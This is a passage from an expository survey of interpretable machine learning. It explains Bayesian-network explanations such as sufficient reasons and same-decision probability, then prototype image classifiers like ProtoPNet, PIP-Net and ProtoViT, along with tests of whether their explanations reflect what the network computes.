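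- The abnormal X-ray is evidence that the patient has a lung disease (strong inference).
- The lung disease, together with the absence of tuberculosis, is evidence that the patient has lung cancer (strong inference).

A reader can follow this explanation without knowing any probability theory. To measure how much it leaves out, Sevilla multiplied the effects of the arguments together and compared the result with standard updating, using 200 random sets of observations on each of two networks. On Asia, the probabilities were off by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with 17.2 for a method that ignored the observations. On Alarm, the patient-monitoring network, the errors were 8.6 and 22.4 points. So the arguments usually shift the probabilities in the right direction, but on Alarm one answer in twenty was wrong by more than 37 points. Even with Alarm's 37 variables, Sevilla had to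 limit the length of the paths and how many the program could combine. He leaves networks of more than 100 variables to future work.

These arguments are approximate, so Rudin's objection applies to them. They can also mislead doctors about causation, because Sevilla's program writes "causes" whenever an argument follows an arrow forwards and "is evidence that" when it goes against the arrow. Given the network symptom → A, the program would write that the symptom causes disease A, even though the network's probabilities are correct.

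### What settles a decision

Lacave and Díez's three kinds of explanation don't cover whether further information could change a decision. Derks and de Waal add a fourth kind that does, explanation of decisions. One tool for this is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stay the same if the missing information became available. Suppose a doctor treats patients for A when its probability is above 0.5. A patient with the symptom has a 0.69 probability of A, so the doctor treats them. If the doctor first tested for B, the result would be negative with probability 0.655, making A certain, and otherwise positive, lowering the probability of A to 0.10. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.655, so there is about one chance in three that the test would prevent an unnecessary treatment.

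When this probability is 1, nothing still unknown can change the decision. Sufficient reasons are based on this idea. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced them under another name in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They consider networks used as classifiers, which make a yes-or-no decision based on whether a probability reaches a threshold. A sufficient reason is a set of observations that fixes the decision whatever the other observations are, and from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee.

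Their example is a network that decides on university applications from four facts: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and grades. It admits anyone whose probability is at least 0.50. An applicant with all four in their favor gets 0.997. Work experience and good grades are together a sufficient reason for admission, because an applicant with only these two still gets 0.91. With only one of them, the probability falls to 0.04. The applicant with all four has two other sufficient reasons, each made up of three facts. A first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades is rejected. The only sufficient reason for that decision is the exam result together with the grades.

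Unlike Sevilla's arguments, these explanations come with a guarantee, but they leave out the probability. An applicant without work experience but with the other three facts in their favor gets 0.61. Those three facts are a sufficient reason both for that decision and for the decision on the applicant at 0.997, so the explanation doesn't show that the first decision was close.

Sufficient reasons can also be too long or too numerous to be useful. Shih and colleagues trained a simple network to identify the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its classification of one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which listed nine votes. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges this as a general criticism of the approach and shortens the reasons by ignoring combinations of inputs that can't occur. Even for a decision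 tree, which is usually easy to read, the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of variables, according to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023).

To find sufficient reasons, a program first converts the network into a logical formula that gives the same decision for every input. This step is hard in the worst case even for very simple networks, but it has become much faster. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, tested a new algorithm on 554 problems with a limit of four hours each. It solved 492, while the best earlier algorithm solved 166. On one problem with 22 yes-or-no inputs, it reduced the time from almost seven hours to 30 seconds. The resulting formula had 2,453 parts and covered all of the roughly 4.2 million possible inputs.

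The new algorithm also handles more than two possible decisions, so a user can ask what would have led to a particular alternative. Zhang and Darwiche imagine a network that diagnoses one of three types of a disease, numbered 0 to 2. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate gets a diagnosis of type 2. The diagnosis would have been type 1 if only the blood pressure had been normal, and type 0 if the scan had also been negative.

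### Which explanations need a Bayesian network

Much of this is also available for models other than Bayesian networks. A sufficient reason depends only on which inputs lead to which decision. Shih and colleagues say that this holds however the classifier works inside, and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) develops the theory for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs in general. Zhang and Darwiche cite work that applies the approach to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and to neural networks whose numbers are restricted to two values. If an opaque model is small enough to convert, its owner can give applicants sufficient reasons as reliable as those from a Bayesian network.

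The same goes for the Most Relevant Explanation, which Yuan and colleagues say can be applied to any model of a probability distribution. Even causal explanation trees don't strictly need a Bayesian network. Nielsen and colleagues note that any causal model that can predict the effects of interventions would do. An ordinary classifier can't predict those effects, because it has learned only to map inputs to a label.

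A Bayesian network adds named variables between the inputs and the conclusion, with links that someone can dispute. In Zhang and Darwiche's example, the disease affects the test results through two intermediate conditions. A doctor who distrusts a diagnosis can ask whether one of these conditions raises blood pressure, and can change the table if it doesn't. The logical formula gives the same diagnoses, but it contains only the test results, so the doctor can't use it to correct assumptions about the conditions.

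The links also let a user ask which path from the evidence to the prediction matters. Sevilla compares his arguments with SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP can show that bronchitis is important for predicting shortness of breath. It doesn't directly show whether this is because bronchitis makes people short of breath or because it suggests that they smoke and may have lung cancer. In the Asia network, these are two separate paths that a user can compare.

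A name doesn't guarantee that a variable is useful in an explanation, though. Asia contains a node that means "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which its designers included for convenience. In Nielsen and colleagues' test, this node had the highest ratio of any explanation for an abnormal X-ray, at 19.6, although a patient would want to know which disease they had.

The other advantage is that the network can show whether changing a feature would change the disease, provided the graph is right. A patient who learns that normal blood pressure would have changed the diagnosis from type 2 to type 1 might conclude that a drug for blood pressure would change the disease. An opaque classifier that made the same decisions would yield the same explanation but give no reason to doubt this conclusion. In the network, the arrows run from the disease to the conditions and then to blood pressure, so a drug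 for blood pressure would change the diagnosis but not the disease. If the true arrow ran from blood pressure to the disease, the network would still give the same answer, and the patient might go without a drug that would have helped.

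## How a prototype network classifies

Someone would have to record features such as a red crown or barred wings before a Bayesian network like those above could identify a bird from a photograph. A prototype network avoids this step by using pieces of training images in place of named features. Its explanations have the form "this part of the photograph looks like that part of a known bird".

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the standard example of a prototype network, and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. Training requires only the species name for each photograph, so nobody has to mark the birds' heads and wings.

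### From pixels to similarities

ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Its filters come from earlier training on a large collection of everyday photographs, and ProtoPNet's training then adjusts them.

The backbone turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 latent patches. Each patch is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and lines up with a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the image.

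A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total. It compares every prototype with all 49 latent patches by computing the squared distance d², which is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

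| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The formula gives very close matches a much higher similarity than looser ones. Between 0.001 and 0.1, each tenfold increase in d² lowers the similarity by about 2.2 points. The similarity never quite reaches zero, so even a poor match adds a little to the score.

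For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the image. It then computes each species' score as a weighted sum of these largest similarities.

### Scoring a woodpecker

Chen and colleagues show part of this calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. These are the points for the correct species:

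| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| A third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| All others | | | 15.807 |
| Total | | | 32.736 |

If ε is 0.0001, the squared distance is about 0.0014 for the head and 0.012 for the wing. The head is therefore a much closer match, although its similarity is only about one and a half times that of the wing.

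The network does the same for every other species. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the three similarities in the example are between 1.9 and 2.5, and the total score is 16.886. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all species. The red-bellied woodpecker's score is 15.85 points higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker's, which makes it about 7.6 million times as probable.

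Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the three prototypes in the table account for only about half of the score. An explanation that shows only the best matches leaves out many weaker ones, which together can add just as much to the score.

### Three stages of training

At the beginning of training, the prototypes are arbitrary vectors. In the first stage, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimize

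classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. The classification error is large when the network gives the correct species a low probability.

For each training image, the program finds the smallest squared distance between any of the image's latent patches and any prototype of its own species. The cluster cost is the average of these distances. Minimizing it pulls at least one patch of every image toward a prototype of the right species. The separation cost is the same average calculated with prototypes of other species, with a minus sign, so minimizing it pushes patches away from those prototypes. If an image's smallest squared distance is 0.02 to a prototype of its own species and 0.5 to one of any other species, it contributes 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.5 to the separation cost before averaging.

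The separation cost discourages prototypes that many species share. A patch that shows only that the animal has feathers would be close to patches from every species, so it would be a bad prototype for any of them. The cluster cost is easier to satisfy, because one good match per image is enough. It doesn't require a species' ten prototypes to differ from one another. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such networks, lists redundant prototypes among the main problems of the early designs.

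During this stage, each prototype's weights in the final sum are fixed at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If a patch of a sparrow comes too close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's score falls, and the program can correct this only by changing the latent space.

In the second stage, projection, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same species. Each prototype is then exactly the vector that the backbone computes for one location in one training photograph.

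In the third stage, the program keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and adjusts the final weights. It minimizes the classification error plus a penalty on the size of the weights that link each prototype to species other than its own, which brings most of these weights close to zero. Without the penalty, the network could identify a bird largely by what it doesn't resemble, which is a less helpful explanation. The program can repeat the three stages several times.

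### What projection guarantees

Projection ensures that the network compares each new image with vectors from real training images. If the user sees a woodpecker's head next to a similarity of 6.499, the network computed that score by comparing the new image with a vector from that training photograph. Without projection, the program could still display the nearest training patch, but the score would come from a different vector, possibly one far from any real patch.

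However, moving the prototypes changes the scores, and Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that this may reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that the change is limited under certain conditions. Each species must have the same number of prototypes, m, and each prototype must have a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others. Projection must also move each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from the nearest patch of the image, and that patch must still be the nearest afterwards. Then no species' score can change in the harmful direction by more than

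m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. If the network classified the image correctly before projection and the lead over the next species was at least twice this amount, the classification stays the same.

The guarantee covers only predictions with a large lead. For any δ between 0 and 1, the product in the brackets is between 2 and 2.25. With ten prototypes per species, the minimum lead is therefore between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ, however little the prototypes move. Even the woodpecker's comfortable lead of 15.85 points is enough only for some values of δ. The conditions also don't hold exactly in practice, because the weights for other species are −0.5 when the program first projects the prototypes.

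Projection also doesn't guarantee that a prototype shows something characteristic of the species, and some prototypes show background instead of a bird. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches closest to these background prototypes usually come from several species, so a program can find and remove them. Even after projection, two patches with similar vectors may look different to a person.

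### Turning a prototype into a picture

After projection, the program knows which photograph a prototype came from and which of the 49 grid positions it had. To show this to a user, it still has to choose a region of pixels, which takes three steps:

1. Put the photograph through the network and compute the similarity of each latent patch to the prototype. The result is a 7 × 7 map.
2. Enlarge the map to 224 × 224, filling in the values between grid positions smoothly.
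3. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest values.

Five percent of the pixels is about 2,500, enough to fill a 50 × 50 square if they were all adjacent. The program marks the matching region in a new photograph the same way, then shows the two rectangles side by side.

This procedure does not affect the classification. The network keeps only the largest similarity for each prototype, wherever it occurs, so shuffling the 49 latent patches would move the rectangles to other parts of the image without changing the scores. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the method assumes a position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph, and that just swapping the grid's rows and columns would make this assumption false.

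The rectangle is also misleading unless a latent patch depends mainly on the pixels underneath it. A patch's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it, which grows with every layer of filters. Carmichael and colleagues report that in most of the backbones previously tested in prototype networks, the receptive field covers the whole image on average, and the smallest average was about 70% of the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

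The drawing procedure determines the rectangle's size and position, and neither training nor projection makes them accurate. The rectangle could still be accurate when the receptive field is large, since distant pixels may have little influence in practice. But its accuracy needs separate evidence, even though the scores are exact.

### From the Bayesian Case Model to ProtoPNet

Rudin helped develop ProtoPNet and two earlier models that led to it, one of which is Bayesian. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) presents this model, which sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, always a real observation, and a list of the features that matter. In an example with 240 cartoon faces, the prototype of one cluster is a green, square face, and the only features that matter are its color and shape.

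The model assumes that members of a cluster tend to share the prototype's important features. In the example, when color is important to a cluster, the prototype's color gets a weight of 51 and every other color gets a weight of 1. If there were three colors, a face in the green cluster would be green with an average probability of 51/53, or 96%. Unimportant features can take any value.

ProtoPNet doesn't provide such a list of important features, so its users can't tell what makes two patches similar. Elhadri and colleagues describe a later network, LucidPPN, that adds information about color but doesn't separate shape from texture.

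The Bayesian Case Model needs data whose features someone has already defined. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network to learn the features. Its main example uses images of handwritten digits. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of each image into 40 numbers, and the network classifies the image by its distances to 15 prototypes in this latent space. Each prototype represents an entire digit. A decoder trained to turn the 40 numbers back into an image also turns each prototype into a picture.

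Two terms in the training objective make these pictures realistic. One pulls each prototype toward at least one training image in latent space, and the other pulls each training image toward at least one prototype. The network classified digits about as accurately as an ordinary one. According to Chen and colleagues, though, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

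ProtoPNet solved this problem by removing the decoder. Because projection makes each prototype identical to a real latent patch, a program can crop the prototype's picture from the original photograph. ProtoPNet also compares parts of images instead of whole images, so it can match a bird's head to one photograph and its wing to another.

### Prototypes in a decision tree

A ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes, too many for anyone to read in full. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges a smaller number in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype, and an image goes right if it contains that prototype and left if it doesn't. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, black wing and lack of a black stripe near the eye.

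During training, each image goes both ways at each branching point. If d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch, the share that goes right is e^(−d), and the rest goes left. At a distance of 0.1 the share is 0.90, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.37. If these are the distances at two successive branching points, the leaf reached by going right and then left gets a weight of 0.90 × 0.63, or 0.57. Each leaf has its own probabilities for the species, and the prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities over all leaves. Sending each image both ways lets the program improve the prototypes gradually, which would be difficult if each image went only one way.

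The tree for birds starts with 511 prototypes. After training, the program removes the leaves that favor no species and the branches that are then unnecessary. About 202 prototypes remain, which the program then projects. To classify a new image, the program can follow just the path to the leaf with the highest weight. This takes about eight decisions on average and gives the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of images.

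A disadvantage of using absent features is that other classes may lack them too. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, imagine a tree that identifies a sparrow because the bird has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which many other birds also lack.

### Prototypes that species share

Sharing prototypes between classes also reduces their number. Two species of warbler may both have yellow feathers, but ProtoPNet has to store separate prototypes for each species. ProtoPShare trains a complete ProtoPNet and then merges similar prototypes. A later network by Rymarczyk and colleagues, ProtoPool, learns during training which prototypes to share.

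ProtoPool has a common pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species, and each species has up to ten slots to fill from it. At the start, every prototype has the same small probability in each slot. Training gradually concentrates the probability until each slot has a single prototype. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of one species. Projection works as before, except that the nearest patch may come from any species that uses the prototype.

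ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the image from its largest. In one example, a prototype of black and white striped wings has a largest similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype that matched everything in the image equally well, such as a patch of plain sky, would score close to zero. This discourages prototypes that depend on the background.

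### Contrastive training in PIP-Net

Sharing and pruning reduce the number of prototypes, but they can make each one harder to understand. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with drawings of two children who are happy whenever the sun or a dog is in the picture. A network trained only to tell happy pictures from sad ones can place the sun and the dog close together in latent space and use one prototype for both. It would classify the pictures correctly, but a user would be confused to see the sun as an explanation for a picture of a dog.

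PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. The program makes two altered versions of each training image, for instance with different colors, that a person would still recognize as similar. For each patch, the network produces a list of probabilities that say which prototype the patch belongs to. If u and v are the lists for the two versions of a patch, the training cost is

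−log(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … )

If both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, the sum is 1 and the loss is zero. If both divide it evenly between the same two prototypes, the sum is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The network could reach zero loss by assigning every patch in every image to a single prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images. This contrastive training continues while the network learns the classes.

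The rest of PIP-Net is simpler than ProtoPNet. Each prototype's presence score is its highest probability over all patches. Each class score is a weighted sum of these presence scores. No weight is negative, and more than 99% are zero. One version of PIP-Net uses about ten prototypes to classify a bird, four of them for the predicted species.

Because a presence score can be zero, PIP-Net can also abstain. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trained it to recognize breeds of cats and dogs, then set a threshold that accepted 95% of the pet photographs. The same threshold accepted 0.9% of photographs of cars and 12.9% of photographs of birds, which have more in common with pets than cars do.

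PIP-Net does this without storing vectors for comparison. Each prototype is one output of the backbone, and the patches that a user sees are training patches that score high on that output. They show what the prototype tends to respond to, but unlike a projected patch in ProtoPNet, none of them is the prototype itself.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and compute a vector, or token, for each one, combining information from all the squares. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoViT, a prototype network that uses a vision transformer as its backbone. It is designed to let a prototype follow the shape of a body part, which a fixed rectangle can't do.

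A ProtoViT prototype consists of several smaller vectors. The program pairs the small vector and the token that are most alike, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (from −1 to 1), and sets both aside. It then looks for the next best pair among the tokens close to the last one paired, and continues until every small vector is paired. The prototype's similarity is the sum of these cosines. Training can switch off unnecessary small vectors, in which case the program scales up the sum to make prototypes of different sizes comparable. For example, if one of a prototype's four small vectors is switched off and the other three have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its similarity is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

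ProtoViT keeps the projection step. ProtoPFormer, another transformer version, left it out because its accuracy fell after projection. Ma and colleagues think the accuracy fell because the prototypes were not close enough to any real patch. They argue that a network without projection is no more interpretable than an ordinary one, because its prototypes are arbitrary vectors that could be very different from even the nearest training patch.

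But projection doesn't solve the problem of location. Before comparing a token with a prototype, ProtoViT subtracts from the token a vector that summarizes the whole image, so each comparison includes information from outside the squares that the user sees.

More recent designs rely even more on large backbones. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes features from general-purpose vision models and groups similar features to find prototypes. The method is meant to give each class prototypes of clearly different parts, instead of several versions of the same part.

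### Similar methods

Nearest-neighbor classification is one of several other methods that compare images with examples. It compares a new image with every training image and gives it the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. It needs no training, but it has to keep all the data, and Li and colleagues note that it tends to do poorly on raw pixels. A prototype network stores a limited number of examples and learns both which ones to store and the latent space in which it compares them. The two methods are most similar in a special case that Li and colleagues describe, where each class has one prototype and the network chooses the class of the nearest prototype.

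"Prototypical networks", or ProtoNets, have a similar name but a different purpose, which is to recognize new classes from only a few labeled examples. The prototype for each class is the average of its examples' latent vectors. If three images had the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the prototype would be (1, 1), which isn't the vector of any of the three images. People don't need to be able to look at these prototypes, so ProtoNets have no step like projection.

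Researchers can also add prototypes to a finished network as a post-hoc explanation. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, do this for networks that average their latent patches into one vector v and multiply it by a table of weights A to get the class scores. EPIC multiplies v by another table, U, and then cancels the effect by using AU⁻¹ in place of A:

(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = Av

Any invertible U gives the same scores, so EPIC can choose one that makes the numbers in the new vector easier to interpret. It illustrates each number with the five training images in which that number is largest. It adjusts U so that the strongest patch in each image has high purity, meaning a high value for that number and low values for the others. If a patch had only two numbers, 3 and 4, its purity for the second would be 4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.8. If the numbers were 0 and 5, the purity would be 1.

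EPIC's explanations may look much like ProtoPNet's, but EPIC's example images don't affect the scores. Replacing the woodpecker's head in ProtoPNet with another bird's head would change the stored vector and therefore the scores, while replacing the images in EPIC would change only what the user sees. EPIC's contributions add up to the network's real score, but a different U would divide that score differently and could come with different examples. PIP-Net's example patches are also only illustrations. However, PIP-Net's training shapes the backbone around its prototypes, while EPIC has to use what the finished network has already learned.

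## Whether prototype explanations describe what the network computes

A prototype network's explanation has the form "this part of the photograph looks like that part of a woodpecker, so the bird is a woodpecker". Anyone who accepts it is accepting four claims:

1. The class score is the sum shown.
2. The evidence comes from the region shown.
3. "Similar" means what a viewer takes it to mean.
4. The picture represents the prototype.

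Rudin's argument for interpretable models assumes that the explanation is the model's own calculation. In a prototype network, only the weighted sum of similarity scores is certain to meet that standard. The explanation's other claims depend on what the backbone computes, so researchers have to test them.

### The sum

ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity by a weight to get points, and the class score is by construction the sum of those points. However, a score sheet can leave out much of the sum, as in the woodpecker example. *Tell me why* (2025) reports that the prototypes shown often contribute less than half of the prediction. It proposes printing their share on every score sheet, which should be easy because the network has already calculated all the points.

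Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that the last stage of ProtoPNet's training gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own species. A bird's woodpecker score could then fall because its wing looks like a woodpecker's wing. Such an explanation would make little sense even though the arithmetic would be correct. Huang and Xue's network avoids this by using only positive weights, which add up to one for each species.

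### Drawing the region

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether the pixels a user sees are the ones that affect the similarity. They masked the pixels a drawing method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how far the similarity fell. On a scale where 200 means it didn't fall at all, ProtoTree's own drawing method scored 196 for its bird prototypes, so the pixels it highlighted had almost no effect on the similarity.

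A method called Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) did better, with a score of 153. It starts from the similarity and traces it back through the layers of the network to individual pixels. The choice of method can completely change what a user concludes about the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a highlighted area as background if less than 5% of it lay on the bird:

| Areas that seem to show background | Network's own drawing | PRP |
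|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, matches in new photographs | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet, matches in new photographs | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Only one of ProtoTree's prototypes was mostly background, although the network's own pictures suggest that it often recognized birds by the branches behind them. The mismatch between pictures and prototypes is smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers had cropped its photographs to the bird, so even an inaccurate rectangle would usually land on it. Inaccurate pictures can also hide a real fault. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ProtoPNet's pictures sometimes concealed that the network was relying on an irrelevant mark in the image, such as a watermark.

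If a prototype explanation shows the wrong region only because of how the region is drawn, better visualization corrects the error. But PRP is a post-hoc method, so it needs the same testing as any other saliency map. It also can't help if the evidence is spread across the image, since no small region would be correct to show.

For the convolutional backbones in this study, the evidence seems fairly local. With one backbone, masking less than 2% of the image reduced the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes by more than 80% on average, though with another it took about 7%. This shows that those pixels were necessary, but the rest of the image may also have contributed.

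### Testing regions in isolation

Vision transformers are more likely to draw evidence from all over the image, because their attention layers let every token take in information from all the others. The token at a wing's position may therefore contain evidence from the head or the background. The explanation then credits one region with evidence that comes from others, which is called leakage.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how much existing networks depend on leakage. Its isolation test runs each region that a trained network uses in its explanation through the network with all other patches removed, then combines the results by the network's usual rule. If the evidence attributed to each region came from that region, accuracy should stay about the same.

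A network might also fail this test because it has never seen isolated regions before. The researchers therefore retrained the last four blocks of layers and the final scoring step under isolation. They tested four prototype networks, as well as PDiscoFormer, which classifies an image from a fixed set of parts that it discovers during training, and SOP, which already encodes groups of patches separately. These are the results on CUB-200, the standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species:

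| Accuracy | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

ProtoViT's accuracy was barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing. ProtoPNet lost about half of its accuracy and recovered little of it in retraining. This version of ProtoPNet has a transformer backbone, so the figures don't apply to the original convolutional one. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its lost accuracy, so it had been relying on leakage that it mostly didn't need.

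Several checks suggest that the loss of accuracy is not an artifact of the test. When Tomczyk and colleagues treated the whole image as one isolated region, ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' network were exactly as accurate as before. ProtoPNet's regions together covered the entire image, so isolating them removed no pixels and only stopped the exchange of information between regions. More retraining didn't help either, since Zhu and colleagues' network was less accurate with all twelve blocks retrained (76.8%) than with four.

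ProtoViT is a special case because its regions are so small, covering 16% of the image on average. Encoding them together as a single region gave an accuracy of only 22.3%. With larger regions and retraining, accuracy reached 44.8%, still 38 points below the original. Small regions therefore explain some of the drop, but not all of it.

Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that leaks, because the loss also depends on how much isolated regions differ from the network's training images.

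### Removing a part

A more direct test is to remove a part from the photograph and see how much evidence the network still finds there. If a wing contributes 2.0 points and still contributes 1.7 after someone paints over it in a plain color, 85% of its evidence has survived. Tomczyk and colleagues did this with 200 photographs, using the image's average color:

| | Evidence that survives removal of the part | Correlation between claimed and actual effect |
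|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 85.6% | 0.23 |
| PDiscoFormer | 66.0% | 0.34 |

Some of what remains could be a basic level of similarity that even a plain patch would have. That is a less likely explanation for the last column, which compares the order of the parts by claimed contribution with their order by how much removing each one changed the result. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A user would therefore have learned little from any of these explanations about which part mattered most.

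The reverse test, which removed everything except the part, changed ProtoPNet's evidence by 49.0% but ProtoViT's by only 9.8%. ProtoViT's evidence thus remains after removing either the part or everything else, which suggests that much of the same information is available in several places. A 10% change may still be enough to alter the answer when the network is choosing among 200 similar species.

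A larger backbone can make the explanation worse. With a backbone about twelve times as large, Zhu and colleagues' network was slightly more accurate on birds. But on 300 test photographs, it could identify 90.0% of the birds using only the patches it assigned to the background, and only 9.3% using only those it assigned to the object. Its explanations show parts of the object, so a user would see almost none of the regions that contained the evidence.

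### A network with isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues also built a network, IsoPartFormer, that can't leak in this way. It works in four steps:

1. Separate the object from the background and divide it into six parts, which should be the same parts in every image. This takes no human labeling of parts.
2. Encode each part from its own patches only, with positions measured from the center of the part.
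3. Encode each of the 15 pairs of parts by running the two parts through the last few blocks together.
4. Compare each part and each pair with the corresponding prototype of every class, and add up the results.

Part k contributes the following to the score of a class:

s × wₖ × (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1)

Here fₖ is the part's vector, Pₖ is the prototype, wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, and s is a scale the network learns. A perfect match has a cosine of 1 and leaves the score unchanged, while any other match lowers it. If s were 40, a part that covered a quarter of the bird and had a cosine of 0.9 would contribute 40 × 0.25 × (−0.1), or −1 point. The pairs have a similar formula and let the network use combinations of parts, but the explanation lists them separately.

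With isolation, 5.9% of a part's evidence remains after the researchers paint over the part, compared with 86.0% in a version with the same parts and prototypes but ordinary attention. This is the clearest evidence that attention causes the leakage, because the two versions differ only in their attention. With isolation, the correlation between claimed and actual effect is 0.94 when the researchers remove a part's tokens and 0.90 when they paint over its pixels. With ordinary attention, the correlation for painting is 0.31.

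Users can therefore predict what would happen if a part were different. Tomczyk and colleagues took a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird and replaced its wing, inside the network, with the wing of a red-winged blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch. The network then classified the bird as a red-winged blackbird. In all 1,040 such swaps, a user could have calculated the new decision from the original explanation and the new part's score. This test left out the pairs. In the version with ordinary attention, the same calculation was right 84.4% of the time.

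Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points lower than that of the same network with ordinary attention. With the larger of two backbones, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.9% on birds, from 94.6% to 91.5% on aircraft and from 95.0% to 93.3% on cars.

The guarantee applies only after the network has divided the image into parts. This step uses the whole image, so changing one part can move the boundaries of the others. When Tomczyk and colleagues repeated the division after painting over a part, the correlation between claimed and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Swapping in the background from another photograph changed the classification of 21.5% of the birds, even though the explanation gives the background no role. The version with ordinary attention had the same weakness, and its correlation fell to 0.06, so isolation still helps considerably.

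IsoPartFormer fixes only the claim about which region the evidence came from. It still compares vectors from a large, opaque backbone, so a user who knows that the evidence came from the wing doesn't know which feature of the wing mattered. Its prototypes are trained vectors, and the training images shown beside them are only the closest examples.

### What the network treats as similar

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network scores as similar the same patches that people see as similar. They found exceptions in both directions.

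In one experiment, researchers chose a prototype of a bird's head that ProtoPNet had correctly matched to the head in a new photograph. They then used a program to adjust each color value in the photograph by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so as to raise the prototype's similarity to the bird's stomach and lower its similarity to the head. People couldn't see the difference, and the network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher similarity than in the original match to the head.

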